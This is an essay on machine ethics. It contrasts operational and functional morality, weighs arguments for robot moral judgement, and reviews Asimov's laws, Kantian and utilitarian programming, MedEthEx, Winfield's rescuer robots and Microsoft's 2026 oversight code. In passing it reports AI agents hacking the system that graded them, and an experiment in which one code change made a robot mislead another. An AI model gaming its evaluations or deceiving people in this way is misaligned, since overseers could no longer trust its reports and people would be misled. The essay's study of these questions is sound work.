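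In 2010, Allen mentioned automatic sentries on national borders as machines already in use. A sentry gun might fire at anyone who enters a strip of land, on the assumption that only an enemy would be there. Such a gun has a lot of autonomy, since nobody approves each shot, but almost no moral sensitivity. Someone made the moral decision before the gun was switched on, by adopting that assumption. If a lost child wanders into the strip, the assumption is false and the gun cannot detect this. Its designers fixed its responses in advance, as with any operationally moral machine, but did not ensure that it would behave well. Because "operational morality" is partly a term of approval, being predictable is not enough for a machine to qualify.

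The bank program shows how easily a moral decision can pass for a technical setting. Suppose the program estimates the probability p that a purchase is fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs L, and wrongly blocking an honest customer costs C. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (L + C).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss L from a fraudulent purchase is $500. If the bank sets the harm C of wrongly blocking a card at $10, it should block any purchase with more than about a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If it sets C at $200 because the customer may be a traveller stranded far from home, the cut-off rises to about 29%. The program does the same arithmetic in both cases, so whoever chose C decided how much the traveller's trouble matters, possibly without noticing that this was a moral question. If the program instead estimated C for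 each customer from the hour, the distance from home and whether the person had another way to pay, that would be a small step towards functional morality.

### Foresight or mechanism

These cases make the line between the first two levels less clear, because Wallach and Allen draw it in two ways. In his 2009 editorial *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach calls machines operationally moral to the extent that their designers can predict all the situations they will encounter. Machines that face situations beyond those predictions will need functional morality, which he explains as processing an array of moral considerations in selecting a course of action. The first criterion depends on what people knew, while the second depends on what happens inside the machine.

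The tests can give different results. The border gun meets a situation that its designers failed to predict, and it processes no moral considerations, so it is neither operationally nor functionally moral when the child walks in. A program that weighed a patient's wishes against her welfare in a handful of cases, whose outcomes its designers had already checked one by one, would pass both tests. Wallach's wording partly allows for this, since he says that unpredictable machines will *need* functional morality, not that they will have it.

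The difficulty is clearer when the rule table is large. Suppose the care robot considers three yes-or-no facts about each refusal: whether the medicine is vital, whether the patient seems confused, and whether she has already refused twice today. There are eight combinations, and a designer can write the right response to each on a single page. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a designer who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need about six years. In practice the designer would choose a weight for each fact and a threshold, and have the robot call a nurse whenever the total reached the threshold.

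Someone who filled in all million rows would have produced an operationally moral machine, because all the moral thinking would have happened in those six years. The robot would only look up the results, and the size of the table would not give it a capacity to assess situations. The weighted program is harder to classify because it reaches verdicts on combinations of facts that nobody considered. Its designer has fixed the method but not the individual responses. With only three facts, the same method would be fully predictable. Adding facts therefore moves the program towards functional morality if the test is whether its responses can be foreseen, but not if the test is its mechanism, since only the length of the sum has changed.

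People get many of their principles from parents and teachers, and we still say that they apply those principles themselves. The weighted program may likewise be assessing something, even though its designer chose the weights. A better reason for caution is that the program can consider only what is on its list. If the patient refuses because a visitor has frightened her, and no entry covers fear, the program cannot take it into account. It therefore has at most a narrow functional morality. The mechanism test seems right for the functional level, because we want to know whether a machine in an unforeseen situation can register what matters there. Foresight remains the right test for the operational level, where the designers' knowledge keeps people safe.

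### Where a trained model fits

Language models are hard to fit into either scheme, because their responses aren't written in advance and nobody can easily tell how they reach them. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that earlier frameworks, including these two, often emphasised internal moral reasoning or rule-based designs and so suit language models badly. The criticism is only partly fair. Moor allowed that a robot might acquire ethical insight by training a neural network, and Wallach and Allen discussed learning and evolution at length in their book. But these earlier writers generally hoped to find an identifiable process of moral assessment inside the machine, which is hard to do in a network with billions of parameters.

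Brophy instead proposes judging "functional morality" by observable behaviour. On this view, a system is fit for a morally important role if it reliably acts much as a human moral agent would, responds to the relevant features of the case, accepts correction and gives people satisfactory explanations. Brophy assumes that the system has no moral agency and describes it as simulating a moral agent. Brophy illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios involving an autonomous public bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o already gave impressive judgements about them.

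Wallach and Allen use "functional morality" to mean a capacity that a machine has, while Brophy uses it to mean a standard that the machine's behaviour meets. The million-row table would meet Brophy's standard in every situation it covers, which may be all that matters to a passenger on the bus. But that isn't enough for someone deciding whether to send the bus down a new route, because the table contains no answers for situations outside its rows.

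Behaviour can still provide evidence of a capacity if the tests use new cases and change one thing at a time. Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to give moral verdicts and put online in 2021, did badly by this measure. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen recalls that it judged it wrong to mash potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and judged genocide acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. The word "violently" apparently triggered the first verdict, though nothing in the situation was wrong. Delphi is far behind the models of 2026 and is poor evidence about them, but the same method can be used to test them. A model that changes its verdict when the morally relevant facts change, and keeps it when only the wording does, has a much better claim to functional morality.

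Moor thought that a robot's persuasive justifications would be the most credible evidence of its ethical competence, since people often disagree about the verdicts themselves. This evidence is now weaker because language models can produce fluent justifications for almost anything. Brophy warns that such an explanation is often constructed after the decision and may not reflect the process that produced it. Even a well-argued justification can therefore reveal little about whether the model assessed anything.

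Many people shape the moral reasoning of a robot run by a language model. Millions wrote the text that the model learned from, others rated its answers or wrote principles for it, and an operator gave it instructions for the job. None of them decided what to do about this patient and this pill, such as whether to ask a third time, so the robot's reply is not operational in Lin and colleagues' strict sense. Whether it is functional depends on how the model handles refusals that nobody prepared it for. The same robot may also have a limit on how hard its arm can push, which engineers set before it left the factory, and that limit is operational whatever the model does. Moor notes that an agent can be of more than one kind at once. It is often clearer to classify each decision than the whole machine.

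## Whether robots need moral judgement of their own

Operational morality is easier to build and to check than functional morality, so anyone who wants robots to assess moral considerations for themselves needs a reason. Allen and colleagues offered one in 2006, and Wallach and Allen relied on it in their book. It has four steps:

1. Robots and software increasingly act without people directing them.
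2. They will therefore meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
3. Engineers cannot predict how a complex system will respond to new inputs.
4. So the machine itself must be "capable of assessing the ethical acceptability of the options".

The conclusion does not follow from the other three steps alone. Someone who accepts all three could still keep the robot away from unforeseen situations, or have it call a person when one arises. The argument also needs the premise that neither of these options would be good enough, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

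### The 2003 blackout

Wallach and Allen give the example of the 2003 US power blackout. In a passage Peter Danielson quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they describe how automated controls began shutting down plants so quickly that people had hardly any chance to step in.

The power shutdown is a good example of machines acting faster than people can, but a weaker example of machines needing moral judgement. It happened too fast for anyone to decide at the time who should lose power, but the engineers could have decided beforehand. If they had wanted hospitals to lose power last, they could have ranked the customers years earlier, and the control system would only have had to follow the ranking.

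Danielson raises a different objection, that a power network is very unlike a service robot. To include it, Wallach and Allen write about "(ro)bots", a term that covers both physical robots and software. Danielson thinks this makes other programs, such as bots that collect personal information from the web, seem to need decisions as urgently as a power grid does, when they don't. A company that runs such a bot has time to have people check what it does, even if it would prefer not to pay them. Danielson, who had studied the data-mining industry, said he would not accept its assurances that software with built-in moral competence was now protecting his privacy.

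### Autonomy as a choice

The trend towards greater autonomy is hard to dispute. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose by 25% in 2015, to 41,060. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues list robots whose decisions have moral implications, from self-driving cars to machines that guide children through lessons.

People decide how much autonomy to give a machine. Danielson thinks Wallach and Allen's emphasis on autonomy draws attention away from three alternatives. Engineers can separate the robot from most people, as they do in factories and mines, and as a shaft separates a lift from the people around it. They can arrange for a responsible person to intervene. Or they can keep the robot under remote control, as when a surgeon directs a surgical robot's movements in real time. He argues that such robots can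 work in medicine only because of this close control.

All of these raise ethical problems. Los Angeles, for example, introduced rubbish trucks with a robotic arm that the driver operates from the cab. The arm made the second crew member unnecessary, which removed someone who might have noticed a pedestrian in its way. Adding another lookout would remedy this without giving the arm moral judgement.

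Advocates of artificial moral agents often call them inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on its estimate, but the operator decides what to do.

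Formosa and Ryan (2021), who defend artificial moral agents in *Making moral machines*, accept all this about Corti. They also accept that inevitability would not be a reason in favour of anything. They answer that some machines cannot leave the decision to an operator, and their main example is a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency.

### Unforeseen situations and unpredictable machines

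Allen and colleagues explain why engineers cannot predict what a complex system will do. Hundreds of people contribute to one machine, and different companies build its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to something new. Events in 2026 support their argument. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, hacked into the system that was grading their performance.

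Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that machines can be unpredictable, but they think this matters only where it can hurt someone. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but it can only place stones on a board. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where complex machines operate instead of giving them moral competence.

Robbins later developed this into the idea of "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan discuss. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so it never has to avoid hitting a person with a plate. The box for a self-driving car would be a zone with special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that if self-driving cars were confined to such zones, everyone elsewhere would still face human drivers, who may well be more dangerous. Unexpected things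 could also happen inside the zone, such as an animal getting in or the car in front breaking down. They are right that restricting where a robot operates has drawbacks, which could be serious for cars but are negligible for a mining robot.

Unpredictability is also a reason against giving robots moral judgement. If engineers cannot predict how a complex system will respond to new inputs, they cannot predict how its moral assessment will respond either, and adding that assessment makes the system more complex. Researchers have found that a small change can turn an "ethical" robot into a harmful one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call it inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy.

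The best reply starts from their own concession that we can't say what a stranger will do next but can usually assume the stranger won't deliberately hurt us. Similarly, nobody could write down in advance what a good nurse will say to a frightened patient, but everyone can be confident that she won't leave him on the floor. Moral assessment might also make a robot's individual actions harder to predict while making its serious failures rarer.

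Whether it does so in a given machine has to be tested, and the tests are not yet good enough. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. The argument for functional morality concerns situations that nobody anticipated, unlike these scenarios, which people devised in advance.

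### When safety is not enough

Advocates also say that moral competence would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If every machine that might harm someone needed moral reasoning, and leaking personal data counted as harm, an internet-connected kettle would need it too.

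Formosa and Ryan agree that safety features are enough for a kettle, but they describe three kinds of case that such features do not settle. First, a robot can allow harm by doing nothing. Safety features may stop it from pushing someone into a river without making it pull out someone who has fallen in. Second, a robot may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage robot would if it didn't have enough medicine for every patient. Third, safety can conflict with something else that matters, as when a competent patient refuses a pill. They add that these cases call for moral judgement in the robot only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

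Formosa and Ryan's argument from cars is less convincing. They imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves towards the smaller number. They call the car a basic artificial moral agent and its choice an explicit, if simplistic, utilitarian judgement. But its designers decided that only the number of pedestrians matters, and the car just applies that rule. Drivers have too little time to decide in a crash, which is a good reason to settle the matter before the journey, but engineers can do that without giving the car any wider capacity to notice what matters. The patient who refuses a pill is a better case for Formosa and Ryan, because no designer could list all the reasons a patient might have for refusing.

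### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject four reasons for building moral machines that do not depend on unpredictability. One is that such machines would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the public could be asked to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process, and that each would call for a different remedy. An opaque algorithm needs to be open to scrutiny, designers need a code of conduct, and the process needs certification. Formosa and Ryan largely give up the argument from trust. They point out that a simple bomb is more predictable than a weapon that may not explode because it has detected a child, so moral competence could reduce one kind of trust while increasing another.

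A moral robot might also refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that we could say what counts as wrong. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. In another, an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. These examples seem to help their opponents. The breathalyser is an operational device, and it traps the woman because it cannot detect why she is driving. Formosa and Ryan ask why that would be better than a machine that at least tried to judge the case. They also say that a relative would usually fetch the old man his wine.

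Some advocates even expect machines to be better moral reasoners than people. The philosopher Eric Dietrich suggested that humans should "exit the stage" and leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement on us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" requires a known standard of moral truth, which philosophers do not have, and that good moral judgement may need emotions. They also fear that people who hand over moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a machine which considers the relevant facts can do better than a driver acting on instinct, whatever the status of moral truth. That seems correct, but it shows only that machines can do better at particular tasks, not that they should replace humans. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill seriously, and would leave decisions that are not urgent, such as how to vote, to people.

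The last reason is Gips's hope that building ethical machines would teach us about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that human morality depends on emotion, circumstance and evolution, and has little to do with the theories programmers use. Even if the hope is sound, it justifies laboratory research, not selling care robots. The two sides disagree less here than they appear to, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let academics keep studying robots with ethical reasoning skills and propose a moratorium only on commercial robots claimed to have them.

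### How a machine would grow up

All these arguments treat moral judgement as something a robot either has or lacks when it is delivered. People develop it over years, and adults give children more responsibility as the children show they can handle it. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, complains that Wallach and Allen do not address this gradual development. They hope for incremental progress towards full moral agents, and he asks whether machines that are only partly formed could go through a comparable moral development and education.

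Wallach and Allen discuss machines that learn, but a learning method, unlike an upbringing, doesn't settle what a half-trained robot may do or who should supervise it. An obvious answer would be to give a robot more independence as it builds a good record, starting with decisions that a person can easily reverse. This would make the fourth step of the argument much less abrupt, because the robot would begin by deferring to people on nearly everything.

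Wallach and Allen have become more cautious. Allen and colleagues already said in their 2006 article that if artificial moral agents proved too hard to develop or manage, attention should turn to more human intervention. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that machines capable of following moral principles still seemed remote. In a retrospective with Allen for Carnegie Council, more than a decade after their book, Wallach said that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgements until Delphi, which both men criticised.

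Allen was by then working on what he called machine wisdom, meaning an understanding of the limits of one's own knowledge. He wanted mostly people to have this wisdom, at every stage from a product's conception to its use. In 2024 Wallach gave a lecture subtitled "From Moral Machine to Extensive Regulation". According to its abstract, in Robophilosophy's *Keynote by Wendell Wallach*, present and near-future science would not produce AI capable of making even satisfactory choices in complex and uncertain situations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the prediction needs to be checked against new evidence, which tests on familiar dilemmas cannot provide.

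### Deferring to a person

Wallach and Allen reported that engineers often think a robot in difficulty should simply stop and wait for a human being. A little arithmetic shows when that is a good idea. Let H be the harm a wrong decision would do, m the chance that the machine decides wrongly, h the chance that the person does, and D the harm caused by waiting. Deferring has the lower expected harm when

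hH + D < mH, that is, when D < (m − h)H.

With invented figures of 100 for H, 10% for m and 2% for h, the robot should defer if the delay would do less than 8 units of harm. Telephoning a nurse about a refused pill might do 1 unit of harm, so the robot should call. A car that waited five seconds for advice before braking might do the full 100. If the machine's error rate fell to 2%, the same as the nurse's, the right-hand side would be zero and calling her would bring no benefit by this calculation, though people might still want her to decide because she can be held responsible for the result.

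The formula leaves out the nurse's other work. If each robot calls her twice an hour and each call takes three minutes, ten robots will take up all her time. Danielson cites a similar point that the philosopher Robert Sparrow made about military plans, that a few soldiers could not oversee large numbers of robots. The person also has to be ready to respond when called. Allen said that some drivers had died because they did not understand what "self-driving" meant, and suggested training drivers in simulators, much as pilots are trained, for situations where the software is likely to fail.

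The chance that a robot will handle a situation badly varies from case to case, so a robot that is meant to stop and wait for a person has to detect when it may do so. A care robot that mistakes terror for stubbornness will not call anyone. Deferring to people therefore replaces only some of the robot's moral judgement, because recognising a moral problem is itself part of that judgement.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. Its overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within its authorised scope and set no goals of its own. An operator's policies rank above a user's instructions,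 and neither can override the code's absolute limits. Digital Trends notes that a model should fail a task if completing it would require breaking a rule.

Yet under the same draft, a model should weigh the likely harm of a request against the harm of refusing a legitimate one, considering how severe and reversible the damage would be and how directly the request would contribute to it. These are moral considerations, and nobody at Microsoft can assess them for each request in advance. So the company wants its models to judge when to hold back, but not to set out to do good on their own initiative.

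Microsoft's planned tests follow the same pattern. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one in which a model has to stop a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. In another, the model should refuse to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Microsoft admits that many of the 15 behaviours it wants to measure can conflict. It had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027, so there is no evidence of how well the arrangement works.

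Holding back is a sensible default for software that moves files, since a half-finished transfer can usually wait. It is much less safe for a robot halfway through lifting a patient out of a bath. That robot needs at least a safe way to finish or pause. Engineers can design one in advance, but they cannot plan a response to everything that might happen in the bathroom.

### Which robots need it

Machines are becoming more autonomous, and engineers struggle to predict how complex systems will behave. Where people use a machine affects how often it faces situations nobody foresaw. In those situations, it needs moral judgement of its own only if nobody else can decide in time.

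| Machine | Can its makers keep surprises out? | Can a person decide in time? | Moral assessment it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift or factory robot | Largely | Rarely necessary | None |
| Surgical robot | Not entirely | Yes, the surgeon controls it | None |
| Emergency-call adviser | No | Yes | None, if the operator really decides |
| Self-driving car | Only by closing roads to others | Not in an emergency | Little beyond priorities fixed beforehand |
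| AI agent with access to company systems | Partly, by limiting its access | Usually, if it stops | Enough to refuse or stop |
| Care robot in a private home | No | Often, but not always | Enough to notice trouble, and sometimes to act on it |

Among civilian machines, the argument for giving robots their own moral judgement is strongest for care robots. At three in the morning, a care robot's owner may refuse a pill, fall, or ask it to keep something from her daughter, and the nurse may not answer the telephone. The robot may then have to decide what to do by itself. Armed robots that lose contact with their operators face the same problem with far higher stakes, and whether they could make such decisions depends on what they can recognise on a battlefield.

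## Programming an ethical theory into a robot

In the top-down approach to programming a robot to make ethical decisions, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules, work out what a computer would need in order to follow it, and build the software to match. Lin and colleagues contrast this with the bottom-up approach, in which a machine acquires its conduct through learning or evolution. Top-down designs are attractive because people can read the rules before the robot leaves the factory and can trace a bad decision back to the rule that produced it, but this advantage depends on having a theory that a computer can follow.

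### Asimov's laws

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, but a robot can easily do so without knowing it, for example by bringing someone a glass of water full of dangerous bacteria. Asimov later added the words "to its knowledge", which excuses the robot but creates a new loophole. As Lin and colleagues point out, a criminal could divide a murder among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches a cord and a third lights it, and none of them has enough information to recognise the harm.

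Lin and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow rules perfectly and still produce terrible results. The example seems to count more against this wording of the rules than against rules in general. Criminals deceive human accomplices in the same way, and courts ask what the accomplice should have known. A robot could have a similar duty to ask what the cord is for, but someone would have to specify how suspicious it should be.

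The First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Working near an X-ray machine carries a small risk of cancer, so a robot following this law might keep hospital staff away from the machine. Small risks are everywhere, and a robot that acted on all of them would never do its job. Asimov considered dropping the clause. But without it, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence and then let the gun shoot a bystander who wandered into the line of fire, since the robot would have no duty to stop the gun.

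Another failure involves someone bending over a wounded soldier with a knife. If this is an attack, the robot must intervene, but if it is a surgeon operating, intervening could kill the patient. To apply the same law in both cases, the robot has to understand a good deal about medicine, battlefields and human intentions, none of which is in the law.

Susan Leigh Anderson raises a different objection to Asimov's laws, which is that their fixed ranking makes the top duty absolute. She thinks any duty can give way to a weightier one. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but give way when the user is in serious danger. Under Asimov's ranking, a robot with a failing battery would have to obey an order to fetch a newspaper.

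### What Kant's test would need

Kant's test applies to maxims. A maxim states what someone intends to do and why, so a program would have to represent the robot's reason for acting as well as its movements. Suppose a care robot could get a patient to take a pill by falsely telling her that it has no side effects. The program would have to formulate the maxim, model a world in which everyone acts on it, and detect that the plan fails in that world because no patient believes such assurances.

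Formulating the maxim may be the hardest part. "Deceive patients whenever it gets them to take their medicine" fails the test. "Deceive a patient called Ruth about a white pill at 3:07 on a Tuesday" probably passes, because public trust would survive if everyone did that. A person can see that the details in the second maxim were added only to pass the test. A program would need a rule about how general a maxim should be, and Kant's formula does not include one.

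Kant's second formula forbids treating people merely as means to an end. A robot that asks a porter to hold a door uses the porter as a means, and nobody objects. To distinguish this from exploitation, the program would need to represent what the porter wants and would agree to.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) estimates how much computation rules like these require, starting with the simpler Golden Rule. If a robot checks every possible action against its own preferences, ten actions and twenty preferences require 200 checks. This takes little computation but gives bad answers, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anybody there. Checking the preferences of everyone affected is better. With two actions and eight billion people who have five preferences each, that takes 80 billion checks, which a computer could do if anyone could supply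 the data.

Under a more faithful version of the Golden Rule, you apply the rule in the way you would want others to apply it. Stenseke thinks that working out how much computation this would take would require a computational specification of an adult human being. Kant's test has the same difficulty, because it assumes agents who set rules for themselves. The problem in programming Kant's test is therefore mostly how to represent such agents, and faster computers would not solve it.

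### The cost of finding the best outcome

Utilitarianism looks easier to program because it evaluates actions with a sum, such as Gips's weighted total. Lin and colleagues give the standard objection that no one can calculate the utility of every action, and that a robot might not finish the calculation in time. Stenseke makes this objection more precise.

He first gives the machine an oracle, which no real robot has, that reports the moral value of any option in a single step. Choosing the best of n separate actions then takes roughly n steps. But a robot can usually perform more than one action, and actions can combine badly. A sedative and a painkiller might each help a patient but could kill her if given together. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to combine n actions, so four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 possible plans if the order also matters.

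These numbers are small, but they grow quickly as actions are added. With 30 actions there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, even ignoring their order. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish in about a second, but with 60 actions it would need more than 36 years. If the value of each combination could be anything, the computer would have to check every one to find the best.

A real robot also has to predict outcomes without an oracle. One common method is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Stenseke draws one for the trolley problem with eight variables, including rain, a public holiday and whether the operators are stressed. Exact probabilities are easy to calculate in a network that small, but in general calculating them is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. A problem is NP-hard if a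 fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if "perfect" means always finding the best action, but humans cannot do that either. The results describe the worst case, and a care robot choosing between four actions is far from that case. They are a good reason to settle for decisions that meet a "good enough" standard, which requires somebody to set that standard. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

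A robot has to decide which facts to include before it calculates anything. This is a version of the frame problem, and Lin and colleagues think it affects every theory that relies on a single principle. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about three robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious consequence of its own action. The second is designed to work out consequences, but it gets stuck on irrelevant ones. The third fails because it is busy listing the consequences it should ignore. People rarely have this trouble, but nobody has reduced how they avoid it to a short rule that an engineer could copy.

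### Learning how to rank duties

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson began with two simpler programs: Jeremy, which followed utilitarianism, and W.D., which used Ross's prima facie duties. In their later systems, they started from a few prima facie duties rather than a single principle, and looked for a rule to decide between them instead of giving them a fixed order. Michael Anderson says they extract this rule from cases on which people already agree, and the robot uses it to rank its options.

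One of these later systems, MedEthEx, dealt with patients who refuse treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. People scored each option on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then searched for a rule that matched the ethicists' verdicts on its training cases.

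Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that could kill him. He might refuse from an irrational fear of medicines or from a long-held religious belief. Illustrative scores on the Andersons' scale would be:

| Reason for refusing | Option | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Irrational fear | Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
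| Religious belief | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Religious belief | Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |

Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or seriously fail to do the patient good. The worker should therefore try again with the frightened patient but accept the believer's decision, even though the believer may die. A program that simply added up the scores would try again in both cases.

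MedEthEx learned this from four cases, and ethicists agreed with its answers in the other 14 cases possible under its scoring. That is impressive for so little data, but the two patients in the table differ by a single point, and whoever scored their autonomy had already made the difficult judgement. The Andersons later put a similar principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to notify a doctor. A doctor specified how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, so the scores changed as the hours passed.

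The Andersons proposed testing such systems with an "ethical Turing test". Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe it as comparing the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The machine passes if enough of its answers match. The test suits medicine reasonably well, because some ethicists specialise in medical ethics, but it is less useful where the experts disagree.

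### A robot that looks ahead

Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) describes the design that persuaded Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, that robots could be ethical, after he had written that they could not. The robot generates its possible next actions, tests each one in an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, and blocks the unsafe ones. Its ordinary controller then chooses from the rest. Winfield realised that the simulation could also include a nearby person, letting the robot predict which of its actions would do that person least harm. He compared the result to Asimov's First and Third Laws.

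In 2014 Winfield and his colleagues tried this with small wheeled robots. One robot played a person heading for a hole. Another, with the simulator, was heading elsewhere. When it predicted that the "person" would fall in, it reliably left its route and moved into the other robot's path. The researchers then sent two of the "person" robots towards the hole at once. In 14 of 33 trials, the rescuer saved neither. In most of the others it saved one, and in a few it saved both.

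The rescuer failed because it kept recalculating as the others moved and had no rule for sticking to a decision. When both were in about equal danger, a slight movement could reverse its choice, so it turned from one towards the other until it was too late to save either. Each choice may have been correct when the robot made it. Michael Anderson's answer to a near tie is to pick either option when time runs out, and he recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." A programmer could also make the robot commit to its first choice, but it might then keep chasing somebody who had already turned back.

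### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used the same architecture to show how easily someone could misuse it. They placed two Nao robots, each about 60 cm tall, in an arena with two buttons on the floor. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. The red Nao stood in for a person who did not know which was which. The blue Nao knew, and it could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

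About once a second, the blue robot predicted where both robots would end up after each of its five options. It scored each robot's final position with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, while one a metre away scores almost 1. The blue robot then took the option with the highest value, provided that the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

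The blue robot's behavior depended on whose score its code used. When it used the score of the red robot, which stood in for a person, it waved and pointed whenever the red robot headed for the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code to use the blue robot's own score, and it went straight for the reward and ignored the red robot. Finally, they put a minus sign in front of the red robot's score. The blue robot then pointed to the wrong button whenever the red robot was about to choose the right one, although it gained nothing by doing so.

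In Gips's terms, Vanderelst and Winfield had moved the weight from the other person to the robot and then made it negative. The experiment was small, and the red robot's program followed any pointing it saw, which a suspicious human might not do. Even so, a robot that can predict harm to a person in order to prevent it has most of what it needs to cause that harm. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server before running. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse is a job for law and regulation.

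### What a proof can show

Some researchers want more assurance than a few dozen trials can give. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove that its ethical code permits it. They wrote such codes in deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted", and used a theorem prover called Athena to check the reasoning. The proof shows that the permission follows from the code and the stated facts, but it doesn't show that the code is a good one. If a code put a hospital's budget above its patients, the prover would derive just as rigorously that a robot should withhold treatment.

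Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote logic programs that apply the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine can permit a harm that someone foresees as a side effect of doing good, but it forbids using the harm as a means. In the trolley cases, the program may divert the trolley away from five people even though it will kill one person on the other track. It may not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because his death would be part of the plan. Both actions save five people and kill one, so a program that only counted deaths could not tell them apart. Pereira and Saptawijaya showed that a computer can draw the distinction once a person has described which events cause which. Their work does not establish that the doctrine is true, and philosophers still argue about it.

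Formal verification examines the decision-making program itself. Dyoub and Lisi report that Louise Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's simulating robot as a software agent and examined it with a model checker, a tool that works through every state a model can reach. Such a check can show that the agent always takes the option its rules rate highest, but not that the simulation predicts the world correctly. The dithering robot might well have passed, since it could take the highest-rated option at every moment and still fail to save anyone.

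Dyoub and Lisi's method finds faults in the rules before anyone runs them. Their rules are fuzzy, which means a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows how one conclusion leads to another, and search it for missing, redundant, contradictory and circular rules. Suppose one rule says that a confused patient who refuses medicine is at high risk, and a second says to call a nurse at night if the risk is high. A third says not to call at night about a confused patient who refuses medicine. The search would find this contradiction, which is easy to miss in a long list of rules, but it would not show which rule to delete.

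### Systems from 2026

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) puts the ethical rules in a separate program that monitors the robot and intervenes while it works. The robot helps people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Its nine rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, and each has a default and a series of exceptions.

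When a patient stops exercising, for instance, the robot should wait a minute and show the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it should offer encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it should ask on its screen what the patient would like to do, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. This order keeps the robot from calling a nurse over every pause, but it means encouragement comes before any check for pain. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot's main program must handle severe problems.

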